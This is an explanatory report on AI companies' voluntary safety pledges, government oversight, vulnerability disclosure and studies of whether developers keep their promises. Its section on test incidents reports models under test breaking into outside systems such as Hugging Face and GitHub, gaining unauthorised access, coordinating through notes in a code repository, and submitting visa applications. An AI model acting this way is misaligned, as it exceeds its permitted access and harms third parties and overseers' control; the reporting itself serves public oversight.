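On 3 December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, writes that the agency asked the companies to stop and then limit any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with it. VandeHei also reports a request to pause and adds that it is unclear whether every company complied. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work and use it to break encryption.

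On 8 December, the NSA disputed these reports and said that it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026). Anthropic (2026) had published a joint statement by the two companies on 5 December. In it, the companies did not mention a request or announce a pause, but they cited an argument against slowing legitimate research, which suggests that someone had proposed slowing it.

The companies said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had "promptly" told the government. They said they had since restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They were also adding safeguards to stop those models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they had found the weaknesses.

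Both companies brought forward the replacement of their encryption by several years, to the first half of 2027, and these plans are the best public clue to how seriously they take the problem. Under an executive order of June 2026, federal agencies have until 2030 or 2031, depending on the type of encryption, to convert their most important systems, and until 2035 to finish. NIST has since said it will publish a faster timetable for retiring the old standards.

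The companies cited an argument by Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. In her 2026 article, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser accepts that companies should be careful about disclosing a weakness and may need to give others time to prepare, but she objects to slowing the research itself. Cryptographers trust a method because many capable people have tried to break it and failed, so less research would leave everyone with less reason to trust it. She also doubts that a mathematical discovery can stay within one country or a few laboratories. Her article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

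Her case is persuasive over the long run, but a short pause might still help. If only two or three companies have models that can make these discoveries, stopping for six months could give banks and hospitals that much longer to replace their encryption. Work that nobody has done also can't be stolen. A pause would be much less useful if a foreign rival were only weeks behind, and the companies stressed in their statement that American laboratories are not the only ones.

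### When the agency that receives the report wants to use the flaw

The NSA has two jobs that can conflict. It helps protect American systems, and it gathers intelligence by breaking into foreign communications. A weakness that endangers an American bank might also let the NSA read a foreign government's messages, so the agency could gain from keeping the weakness secret.

The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell a product's maintainer about a flaw or keep it secret. Under a charter that the White House published in 2017, an agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the public submits it to a board drawn from intelligence, defence and civilian departments. The NSA runs the board's secretariat. The board weighs the flaw's value for intelligence and law enforcement against the harm that others could do with it. Its members consider how widely people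 use the affected product, how likely someone else is to find the flaw and whether users would install a patch. Agreements with foreign partners and contractors can restrict disclosure.

Soghoian considers the process tilted toward secrecy and thinks it probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. He recalls the Heartbleed bug of 2014, which exposed passwords and encryption keys on many servers. Bloomberg reported, citing two anonymous sources, that the NSA had known of the bug for at least two years and used it. The NSA denied this. Soghoian also asks whether the agency had already found the weaknesses that the AI companies reported in 2026. If it had, an earlier warning would have made replacement cheaper and less rushed. He has no evidence that it did, and only people with access to classified information could say.

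A company that discovers a flaw can still warn others if it reports the flaw and officials keep it secret, which gives some protection against this conflict that the charter does not. Anthropic and OpenAI also told CAISI, which belongs to the agency that sets civilian encryption standards, so the NSA was not the only body that knew. Confining the research to a small team that coordinates with the NSA, as the agency reportedly wanted, would weaken this check because fewer people outside the government would know enough to object.

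In this case the NSA warned the public, and VandeHei reports that it acted sooner than even the companies had expected. That counts against the suspicion that it wanted to keep the weaknesses for itself. Outsiders can't tell how long it held the findings before the warning, because the companies have withheld the dates.

### Tests that broke into real systems

In the summer of 2026, three developers and the British institute disclosed that models being tested had acted against systems outside the test. Most of the details come from Nolan, a notice Anthropic published, and The Philadelphia Inquirer.

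| Who was responsible for the model or test | What happened | Public disclosure | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its models broke into Hugging Face in July | Conference talk in early August; report on 26 August | OpenAI conceded that it could have reacted sooner |
| Anthropic | Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems in three incidents | 30 July | Internal analysis, changes to security and a planned review by METR, an independent testing organisation |
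| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 broke into another company's service and made unauthorised changes | First week of August | Irregular, the contractor involved, blamed a misconfigured test environment |
| UK AI Security Institute | Two models took 19 unauthorised actions in July | By 6 August | New network controls and real-time monitoring |

OpenAI had the longest warning, about two months. At the Black Hat security conference, its researchers traced the July Hugging Face breach back to early May, when AI agents were struggling with their tasks in a test of an unreleased model. The agents began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository, which gradually became a message board they used to divide up work. A rule requiring companies to report only actual break-ins would not have covered this period, when OpenAI could still have prevented the harm.

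The Meta case involved another party, Irregular, whose misconfiguration gave the model internet access it was not supposed to have. Irregular stressed that the model had not escaped from a sealed environment and described the mistake as the same type Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Teams that run such tests could have used an early private warning to check their own settings. The clearinghouse focuses on software vulnerabilities and is not designed to circulate warnings of this kind.

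After a breach, the operator of the affected system needs to know first, so that it can look for damage and shut the intruder out. If the model exploited a software vulnerability, the software's maintainer also needs to know. The service in the Meta case remains unnamed in press reports, so its customers cannot tell from those reports whether the unauthorised changes affected them.

Executive Order 14409 creates no duty to tell any of these people. CAISI's agreements might contain one, but their full terms are not public. Except where incident-reporting statutes apply, a developer can largely decide when to disclose an incident and how much to reveal. Anthropic published its notice before it had finished investigating, while OpenAI's report came weeks after the breach.

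The British incident reversed the usual roles, because a government body ran the test and it affected private parties. GitHub confirmed that the models' activity had broken its terms of service.

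## What developers have promised in writing

Developers largely decide what to disclose, so outsiders can often judge them only by their written promises. The largest developers have signed several joint pledges since 2023, and most have also published their own policies. The pledges' terms differ considerably, and only the 2024 Seoul pledge specifies a point at which a company should stop.

### The White House commitments of 2023

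President Biden announced the first joint pledge on 21 July 2023, with eight commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, joined that September, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024.

The companies promised that their own staff and outside experts would attack new models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming. Testers would check whether a model could help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, exploit software vulnerabilities, or copy itself. The companies would treat unreleased model weights as core intellectual property, limit access to staff who needed them, and watch for insider threats. They would also publish a report on each significant new model, covering its capabilities, limits and safety test results. Other commitments covered sharing information,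 rewarding outsiders who found flaws, and marking AI-generated sound and images.

The promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any then available, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies agreed to keep their promises until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force. Congress has passed no such law, so the pledge arguably remains in effect by its own terms.

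The eight commitments set no condition under which a company must hold back a model. A company could test a model, find that it gave real help to someone building a weapon, publish that finding and release the model anyway without breaking any of them.

### Seoul and the idea of a threshold

In 2023 METR, the testing organisation that Anthropic later chose to review its 2026 incidents, proposed that developers publish protocols for keeping risks at an acceptable level. Anthropic piloted the first such policy that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Before its AI summit that November, the UK government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies. It supported the request with a guide, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, but acknowledged that some of the measures in it might prove infeasible or undesirable.

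At the next summit, in Seoul on 21 May 2024, 16 companies turned the request into a joint promise by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The group was much more international than the one Biden had assembled. It included Mistral AI of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI, the Chinese company now called Z.ai. Nvidia and a few others joined later.

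Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the following summit, in Paris in February 2025. In the framework, each company had to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, explain how it would stay below those thresholds, and say what it would do if a model reached one. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not bring the risk back below the threshold.

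The signatories also promised to secure unreleased weights and repeated most of the practices from 2023. An exception to the disclosure commitments let a company withhold details that would increase risk or that would reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit. The company was still supposed to share more with trusted parties such as its home government.

Each company writes its own thresholds and judges whether its models have crossed them, which weakens these commitments. A developer that sets a threshold very high will seldom have to act on it.

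By 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, including all six that later signed the White House Accord. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined what each framework committed its company to do. It used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from established risk management, to judge how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, and how they govern the whole process. The paper noted that new legislation increasingly builds the frameworks into reporting requirements, which gives their wording more weight than companies may have expected when they signed in Seoul.

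### One threshold, from test to safeguard

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, crossing a threshold to a higher level of capability calls for stricter safety, security and operational measures, according to the original text that METR quoted in 2024. Anthropic modelled the policy loosely on the US biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. It said the goal was safe use, not to prohibit development.

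One threshold concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In 2025, the process under the policy worked roughly as follows.

1. Anthropic defined the dangerous capability. A model would reach the threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it.
2. Staff compared each new model with the last one they had fully assessed. If the new one was notably more capable, they began a full assessment.
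3. The assessors worked out how an attacker might use the model and tested it for the relevant skills. They tried to draw out its best performance, as a determined attacker would, and forecast how its abilities might grow.
4. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, reviewed the results. If they could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, stricter safeguards applied.
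5. One set of safeguards had to make the released model hard to misuse, and another had to protect the weights from theft by most attackers, including criminal groups. The same two executives decided whether the safeguards were good enough, after asking experts inside and outside the company.

*Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), part of the Future of Life Institute campaign group's comparison of AI companies, describes the review and approval steps. Anthropic also had to reapprove the safeguards at least once a year and check that the model stayed below the next threshold up.

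Anthropic first applied the stricter standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold, although it had not established this. The safeguards included the classifiers, described in the previous section, that American and British testers attacked that year. The rule is demanding because doubt alone triggers the safeguards, but a company that waited for proof of danger might get it only from an attack.

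The process nonetheless depends on two executives, one of whom runs a business that earns money from releases. Other developers also rely on internal review. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) describes OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews reports on capabilities and safeguards and makes recommendations to the company's leaders. Google DeepMind has an AGI Safety Council that conducts periodic reviews. The institute found no public safety framework for some of the companies it compared.

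### The Chinese industry pledge

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu AI, signed a set of AI safety commitments organised by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. The alliance has close ties to a research academy under the industry ministry.

The Chinese signatories promised to set up safety teams, test their models before release, protect data, and secure the software and hardware that models run on. They also promised to be more open about their safety practices and about what their models could and could not do, and to support research on advanced risks. These promises are fairly close to those American companies made in 2023. Neither group set a threshold or named a condition under which it would hold a model back.

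That gap matters more for companies that publish their weights, as several of the signatories do, because they cannot take a model back after release. Z.ai signed in Seoul as well, so it has promised in writing to hold back a model whose risks it cannot control. DeepSeek and Alibaba were not among the original Seoul signatories, and they made no such promise in the alliance's text.

### The text of the White House Accord

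News reports used two names for the same statement, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026: the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The reports agree on the date, the signatories and the four layers, and they quote the same sentences. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes the accord's opening statement that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) quotes the same words from what it calls the Joint Commitment. Reports differ on the document's length, probably because they count its pages differently. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two pages, including one of signatures.

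Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" in the accord's title simply means AI. The accord applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models, though it does not define them.

Trump signed the accord with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Later lists name SpaceX in place of xAI because xAI is now part of SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed both the 2023 and the Seoul pledges, are not among the signatories.

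The first layer is internal controls. Companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". They are also to ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. This last duty is new among the joint pledges and responds to the summer's incidents, in which models under test broke into other organisations' systems. Including training is also useful because a promise about released models alone would have missed those cases.

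The second layer requires each company to "empower an internal team" to make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that someone fixes any problems. The team is separate from the people who run the controls. The accord later refers to internal and external auditors, so the second layer looks like a bank's internal audit department, which checks other departments' work.

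The third layer is an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses for itself whether the controls are "operating as intended". Finally, an independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the operating teams and both sets of auditors, and has to see that the company deals with whatever they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to draw up standards and best practices. They accepted that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and committed to the steps whether or not that happens.

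### What the accord leaves out

The phrase "operating as intended" limits what an auditor can find. Suppose a company intends its classifier to stop nine out of ten dangerous requests. An auditor who confirmed this rate could give the company a clean report, even if one in ten was far too many to let through. The accord sets no minimum for the controls and no level of risk that a company must stay below. All six companies had already published their own thresholds, so the accord could have required auditors, in one sentence, to check whether the companies were following them.

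The accord also sets no audit standard. It does not specify which records or models an auditor must see, how much testing is enough, or what makes an auditor independent of a company that chooses and presumably pays it. Deutscher mentions one existing standard, which the start-up AIUC released in 2025 with input from several prominent AI companies. The six signatories might adopt it, write their own at their regular meetings, or each use a different one, which would make the results hard to compare.

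"Independent" is equally open to interpretation when applied to the board committee. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta, so he can decide who sits on the board. A committee of outside directors there would be formally independent of management, but its members would owe their seats to the man whose decisions they were reviewing.

The signatories hope that the four layers will give customers and the public confidence in the technology, but they did not promise to publish any audit, so outsiders might know that an audit took place without ever learning its findings. The companies also did not promise to report problems to the government or submit models for review before release.

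Surprisingly, the accord's first layer also contains no specific duty to stop outsiders from stealing model weights. It concerns what models do to other people's systems. The 2023 and Seoul signatories had both promised to protect unreleased weights, and theft is one of the main ways a criminal group could get a model without its developer's safeguards.

Board committees must make sure that the company remedies any issues, but nothing requires the company to stop selling a model while it works on them. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House had not announced an enforcement mechanism either.

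### From the signing to the first deadlines

Trump told reporters on the day of the signing that about ten people would join a committee to "watch over the whole enterprise". The administration then formed a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI. That period ends in mid-February 2027.

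Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, lead a working group on the accord. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is in charge of building a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". Their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The warning system would add a reporting duty that the signatories had not accepted in September. However, the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its meeting and did not explain what it would do to a company that reported late.

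On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on dates, which the White House published that evening. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates.

| Due by the end of | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Set up an in-house team that monitors the safety of its models; engage an outside auditor; publish a roadmap, with dates, for its technical safety controls |
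| January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls; try to convene a committee of independent directors that checks compliance |

The schedule turns a general promise into steps that outsiders can partly check, such as whether a company has announced its roadmap. Oddly, it requires companies to hire auditors a month before they need any internal standards to audit against, and it sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. The board meeting is only a goal. The internal team's job has shifted from checking that the controls work to monitoring the models, which most of these companies already have someone doing.

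LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding, which seems too strong. The Semafor report behind that description called them "official deadlines" for goals in a "nonbinding accord", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). LaCasse also writes that the consequences for a company that missed a deadline are unknown. None of the dates had arrived by early December, so it was too soon to judge how well the signatories were doing. Deutscher found that several of the practices were already in place. OpenAI, for example, has had a board committee on safety since 2024.

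Several of the companies signed another pledge, the Dumfries House Principles, in the same week. King Charles III had invited them to Dumfries House in Scotland two months earlier, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British conference organisation, drafted the ten principles from the talks. LaCasse lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia as signatories. They promised models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and stay under human control, along with care for the environment, fairness and human dignity. It is unclear whether the principles bind anyone, and a breach would be hard to prove because the promises are so general.

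### The four main pledges side by side

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Chinese alliance, December 2024 | White House Accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 7 companies, 16 by July 2024 | 16 companies from several continents, with a few more later | 17 Chinese companies | 6 American companies |
| Scope | Models more powerful than any then available | Models that match or exceed the most advanced | The signatories' AI models in general | Frontier models, with no definition |
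| Testing | Red-teaming by staff and outsiders | Risk assessment before release and, where appropriate, during training | Safety tests before release | Monitoring in training and deployment; outside assessment of the controls |
| Security of weights | Limits on access and an insider-threat programme | Security controls for unreleased weights | General protection of data and infrastructure | No specific duty |
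| Disclosure | Public report on each significant new model | Published framework, with exceptions for risk and commercial secrets | More openness about practices and limits | Reports to a board committee; no duty to publish |
| Stopping condition | None | No development or deployment if the company cannot keep risks below its thresholds | None | None |

The 2026 accord, the newest American pledge, requires less than the Seoul commitments on thresholds, weights and disclosure. It requires more on company governance, including an outside auditor and a dedicated board committee, neither of which the earlier American-backed pledges required. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have signed the 2023, Seoul and 2026 pledges, and the accord cancels none of their earlier promises. A strict reading of the pledges together could require auditors to test the Seoul thresholds, but the companies have not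 agreed to that reading.

### The argument over the accord

David Sacks, the adviser who had fought the longer review period in May, treated the accord as a success in itself. He wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership, Basu reported. His view has some merit, because the leaders of six companies that compete fiercely, and had argued in public about how dangerous their products are, signed the same list of duties. The companies can no longer easily claim that outside audits are unreasonable or that safety is someone else's job.

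In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation. But he thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

The best argument for a pledge is probably that companies can revise a standard at their next meeting, while a statute might be outdated by the time it passed. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that advances in the technology had made an earlier House task force's AI proposals obsolete, and that consensus in Congress was elusive. This supports a flexible standard but does not explain why the first version has so little in it. The signatories could have promised to publish a summary of each audit, however quickly the technology was changing.

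Trump gave a different reason for relying on the companies. He said the models are so complex that outsiders have great difficulty getting into them. Government testers have had more success than this suggests, as their 2025 work on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards showed. If Trump were right, the accord's third layer would also be hard to carry out, because it requires an outsider to make the same kind of examination.

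Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, rejects the approach altogether. In remarks to NPR that Duball quotes, he called for "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race between developers, which in his view drives unsafe decisions whose consequences fall on the American people. Better internal procedures would not remove that pressure. A board committee may receive an honest report and still decide that a delay would cost too much, because its members answer to shareholders and a competitor may be about to release something similar.

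Some of the people who signed were also cautious. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called the accord "a start", and Amodei told reporters that the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion". In early December Bill Gates asked Congress for mandatory safety disclosures and a separate AI regulator, two things missing from the accord.

On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside warnings from their own staff months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. Critics can fairly say that OpenAI already had people who saw the danger and that this did not help. Supporters could answer that the accord is meant for this situation, since an empowered team could have complained to a board committee. Much of the accord's effect depends on what "empower" comes to mean in each company. The second layer could be the most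 useful part of the accord if the team can halt a test until someone has dealt with its warning, but the signatories did not promise the team that power.

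## Whether developers keep their promises

The 2023 White House commitments are the oldest of the joint pledges, so researchers have had the most time to check them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 signatories on what they had published by the end of 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, taking the wording of each from the pledge. Two team members separately scored every company on every indicator and agreed 76% of the time. The whole team resolved the disagreements.

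The average company passed 53% of the tests. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that joined in September averaged 45%.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The paper gives the average score as 17% in its summary and 23% in its results. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which is listed among the companies that scored zero but has full marks in the detailed table. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies had published nothing that passed any of the three tests. Some signatories hardly develop models themselves, and the authors doubt that it made sense to ask the same of every company.

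The highest average score, 92%, was for marking AI-generated sound and images. This average overstates how well companies did, because those whose models produced neither passed automatically. Anthropic earned four of its 24 points this way.

### From the wording of a pledge to a score

Wang and colleagues scored the commitment on model weights, for example, by splitting it into three indicators and writing a criterion for each. Anthropic's results were as follows.

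| Words in the pledge | What a company had to show | What Anthropic had published | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping weights "in an appropriately secure environment" | Security controls specific to the weights | A plan to protect the weights with measures such as two-party controls | 1 |
| "a robust insider threat detection program" | A programme covering its models or AI services | A reference to an insider-risk programme in its Responsible Scaling Policy | 1 |
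| "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it" | Limits on access to the weights themselves, since limits on code or data did not count | A description of access-management tools that did not specifically mention the weights | 0 |

With two passes out of three, Anthropic scored 67%, the same as OpenAI and Microsoft. The company may well have restricted access to the weights without saying so explicitly, so the zero does not mean that anyone there could copy them. One more sentence in its policy could have earned the point with no change in practice. The pass for insider threats is also weak evidence, because the study could not test whether the programme worked.

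The study therefore measured disclosure, which is at best a rough guide to conduct. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish evidence, and they had good reasons to keep some security measures private. The study also excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so each company controlled its own score and could publish a good policy, ignore it and lose no points. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

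### Scores for the Seoul frameworks

Researchers have mostly judged the Seoul commitments by the safety frameworks that companies wrote to fulfil them. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic's framework the highest score, 34%, and OpenAI's 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. Low scores were likely because the criteria came from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. But a company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 54%. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, which is now expected of signatories to the White House Accord.

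These scores also rate documents. Stelling and colleagues warn that companies may not follow through. They cite xAI, which released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card (also called a system card), although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. Grok 4's cyber abilities exceeded thresholds in an early draft of that framework. The final version, released in August, omitted those thresholds.

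Eight of the 20 signatories missed the Paris deadline and still had no published framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). They included all three Chinese signatories: Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI. Stelling and colleagues also name Mistral AI, Inflection and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. The count of eight seems to include IBM and Samsung as well.

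Without a framework, a company that signed in Seoul has promised to stop at a point it has never defined.

Z.ai and Mistral still had no full framework as of 3 June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its latest comparison of AI companies. Z.ai had signed an international pledge to write its own rules, but the institute's reviewers say it defers to government guidance.

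### The 2026 safety index

The Future of Life Institute published its *AI Safety Index* (2026) in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies using evidence on 37 indicators, and no company did better than a C+. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports the underlying scores as 2.66 out of 4 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind. The experts gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

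The index draws on a company survey as well as public documents, so it can include some unpublished information. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five companies had answered the survey for the first time in the previous edition. But the reviewers choose how much weight to give each piece of evidence, and their individual grades are confidential. Readers therefore can't trace a C in the index to specific evidence, as they can trace a zero from Wang and colleagues to a missing sentence.

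In the Future of Life Institute's summary, the best grade was a B+ for sharing information and a C+ for assessing risk, which is another reason not to treat openness as a substitute for safety. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

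Better evidence would have to come from inside the companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders have done little to check whether developers follow their safety frameworks, partly because little information is public and no standard external audit exists.

### Google's late safety report

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available as an experimental model on 25 March 2025, without a model card. Two weeks later, Fortune (2025) reported that critics saw this as a breach of promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. Google published a six-page card on 16 April. According to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by the activist group PauseAI, the card did not mention outside testing at first. On 28 April, Google added that external testers had taken part, but it did not name them. A longer report followed in late June.

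In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter that called the delay "a troubling breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, underwent rigorous checks by Britain's AI Security Institute and others. But Google has also said that it shared the model with the institute only after the March release, so the institute's findings could have led to later fixes but came too late to affect the decision to release it.

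The complaint about timing is hard to prove because the Seoul pledge did not define deployment or set a timetable for publishing reports. The lawmakers therefore asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model, and to publish its reports on a fixed timetable. PauseAI itself says only that Google violated the "spirit" of the commitment on testing.

The complaint about outside testers is better founded. The signatories had promised to disclose whether bodies such as government institutes took part in testing, and Google did not do this in its reports from April to June. It named the British institute in its reply to the letter, five months after people began using the model.

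OpenAI gave a different defense that year for not publishing a safety report for GPT-4.1. It argued that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. By that logic, a developer could release a very capable model without a report whenever it already had a stronger one.

### Anthropic's rewritten policy

A developer can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it. In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which loosened the terms on pausing. The Future of Life Institute recommended that Anthropic reverse this "walk-back".

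*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the revision, comparing successive versions of seven developers' frameworks. Zhu found 86 changes in Anthropic's new version that affected what the company had to do, when, or how firmly. In 56 of them, Anthropic weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. In the other 30, it strengthened four commitments and added 26.

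Zhu then checked whether someone who read only Anthropic's explanation of the new version could have identified each of the 86 changes. They could not have identified 58 of them. Of those, 27 also failed a more lenient test, which only required the explanation to mention the general type of change. For example, Anthropic did not mention that it had dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

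Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened commitments it had made unilaterally, and it has been more open than most of its competitors. It published a marked-up text for five of its seven revisions, but not for this one, which was the largest. xAI published no explanation for any of its four revisions. Across all seven developers, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them, and developers explained these changes less often than they explained improvements.

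Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide anything, since the people who write such explanations may just be keener to describe what is new. The exact figures also need some caution because Claude, Anthropic's own model, did much of the initial classification and only Zhu checked it. Other Claude models reclassified a sample and reached similar results on the direction of the changes, but they agreed less about which ones the companies had announced.

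Some developers have made their commitments to pause depend on what competitors do. There is a serious argument for this, because a company that stops alone may give up the lead to a less careful competitor. But companies could have made the same argument in May 2024, when Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta signed the Seoul pledge. The pledge's stopping condition makes no exception for competition, so a company could follow its revised policy to the letter and still break the pledge.

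### The warnings at OpenAI

Journalists have found evidence of conduct that the published documents leave out. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of the New York Times report of 29 September, two employees emailed top executives with concerns that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no new security measures.

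Outside researchers told the newspaper that OpenAI at first disregarded their reports too. They had found bugs that let them read OpenAI staff's internal messages, and others that could have exposed the company's code and ChatGPT users' conversations. According to a summary in The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), OpenAI says it is committed to safety and to acting promptly on reported problems.

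A Reuters investigation in November traced OpenAI employees' complaints about operational security back to before the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), which carries the Reuters story, cites five people who said staff took their concerns to top leaders and the board. Anyone with access to OpenAI's main code repository could see details of many projects unrelated to their work. Some of those who complained concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

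OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company is among the most targeted in the world and invests heavily in security. OpenAI said that it keeps its most sensitive work separately under strict controls, and that the main code store does not contain model weights. One of Reuters' sources said that in August the executive in charge of a new security effort moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to it.

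In October, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's recent actions showed its security programme "doing its job". OpenAI found the device, which supports that claim, but many former employees told Reuters the incident hadn't surprised them.

OpenAI had the highest score in the study by Wang and colleagues, but the five indicators it failed included detecting insider threats and empowering its trust and safety teams. Both failures look like useful warnings in hindsight, though neither proved there was a problem, because 13 other companies failed each indicator.

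It is unclear whether the executives broke any promise when they dismissed the warnings. The 2023 pledge committed companies to "empowering trust and safety teams" but gave those teams no specific powers, so a company could listen to its staff, overrule them and still claim to have complied.

### What happened in the chemical industry

The American chemical industry's trade association launched a similar programme, Responsible Care, in 1989. Public trust in the industry had collapsed after a series of accidents, above all the one at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the association's roughly 180 members had to adopt ten principles and more than 100 management practices. The rules covered procedures and left each company to decide how far to cut its pollution. Companies assessed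 their own progress once a year and submitted the results with the chief executive's signature.

The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it had never done so. A board member called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

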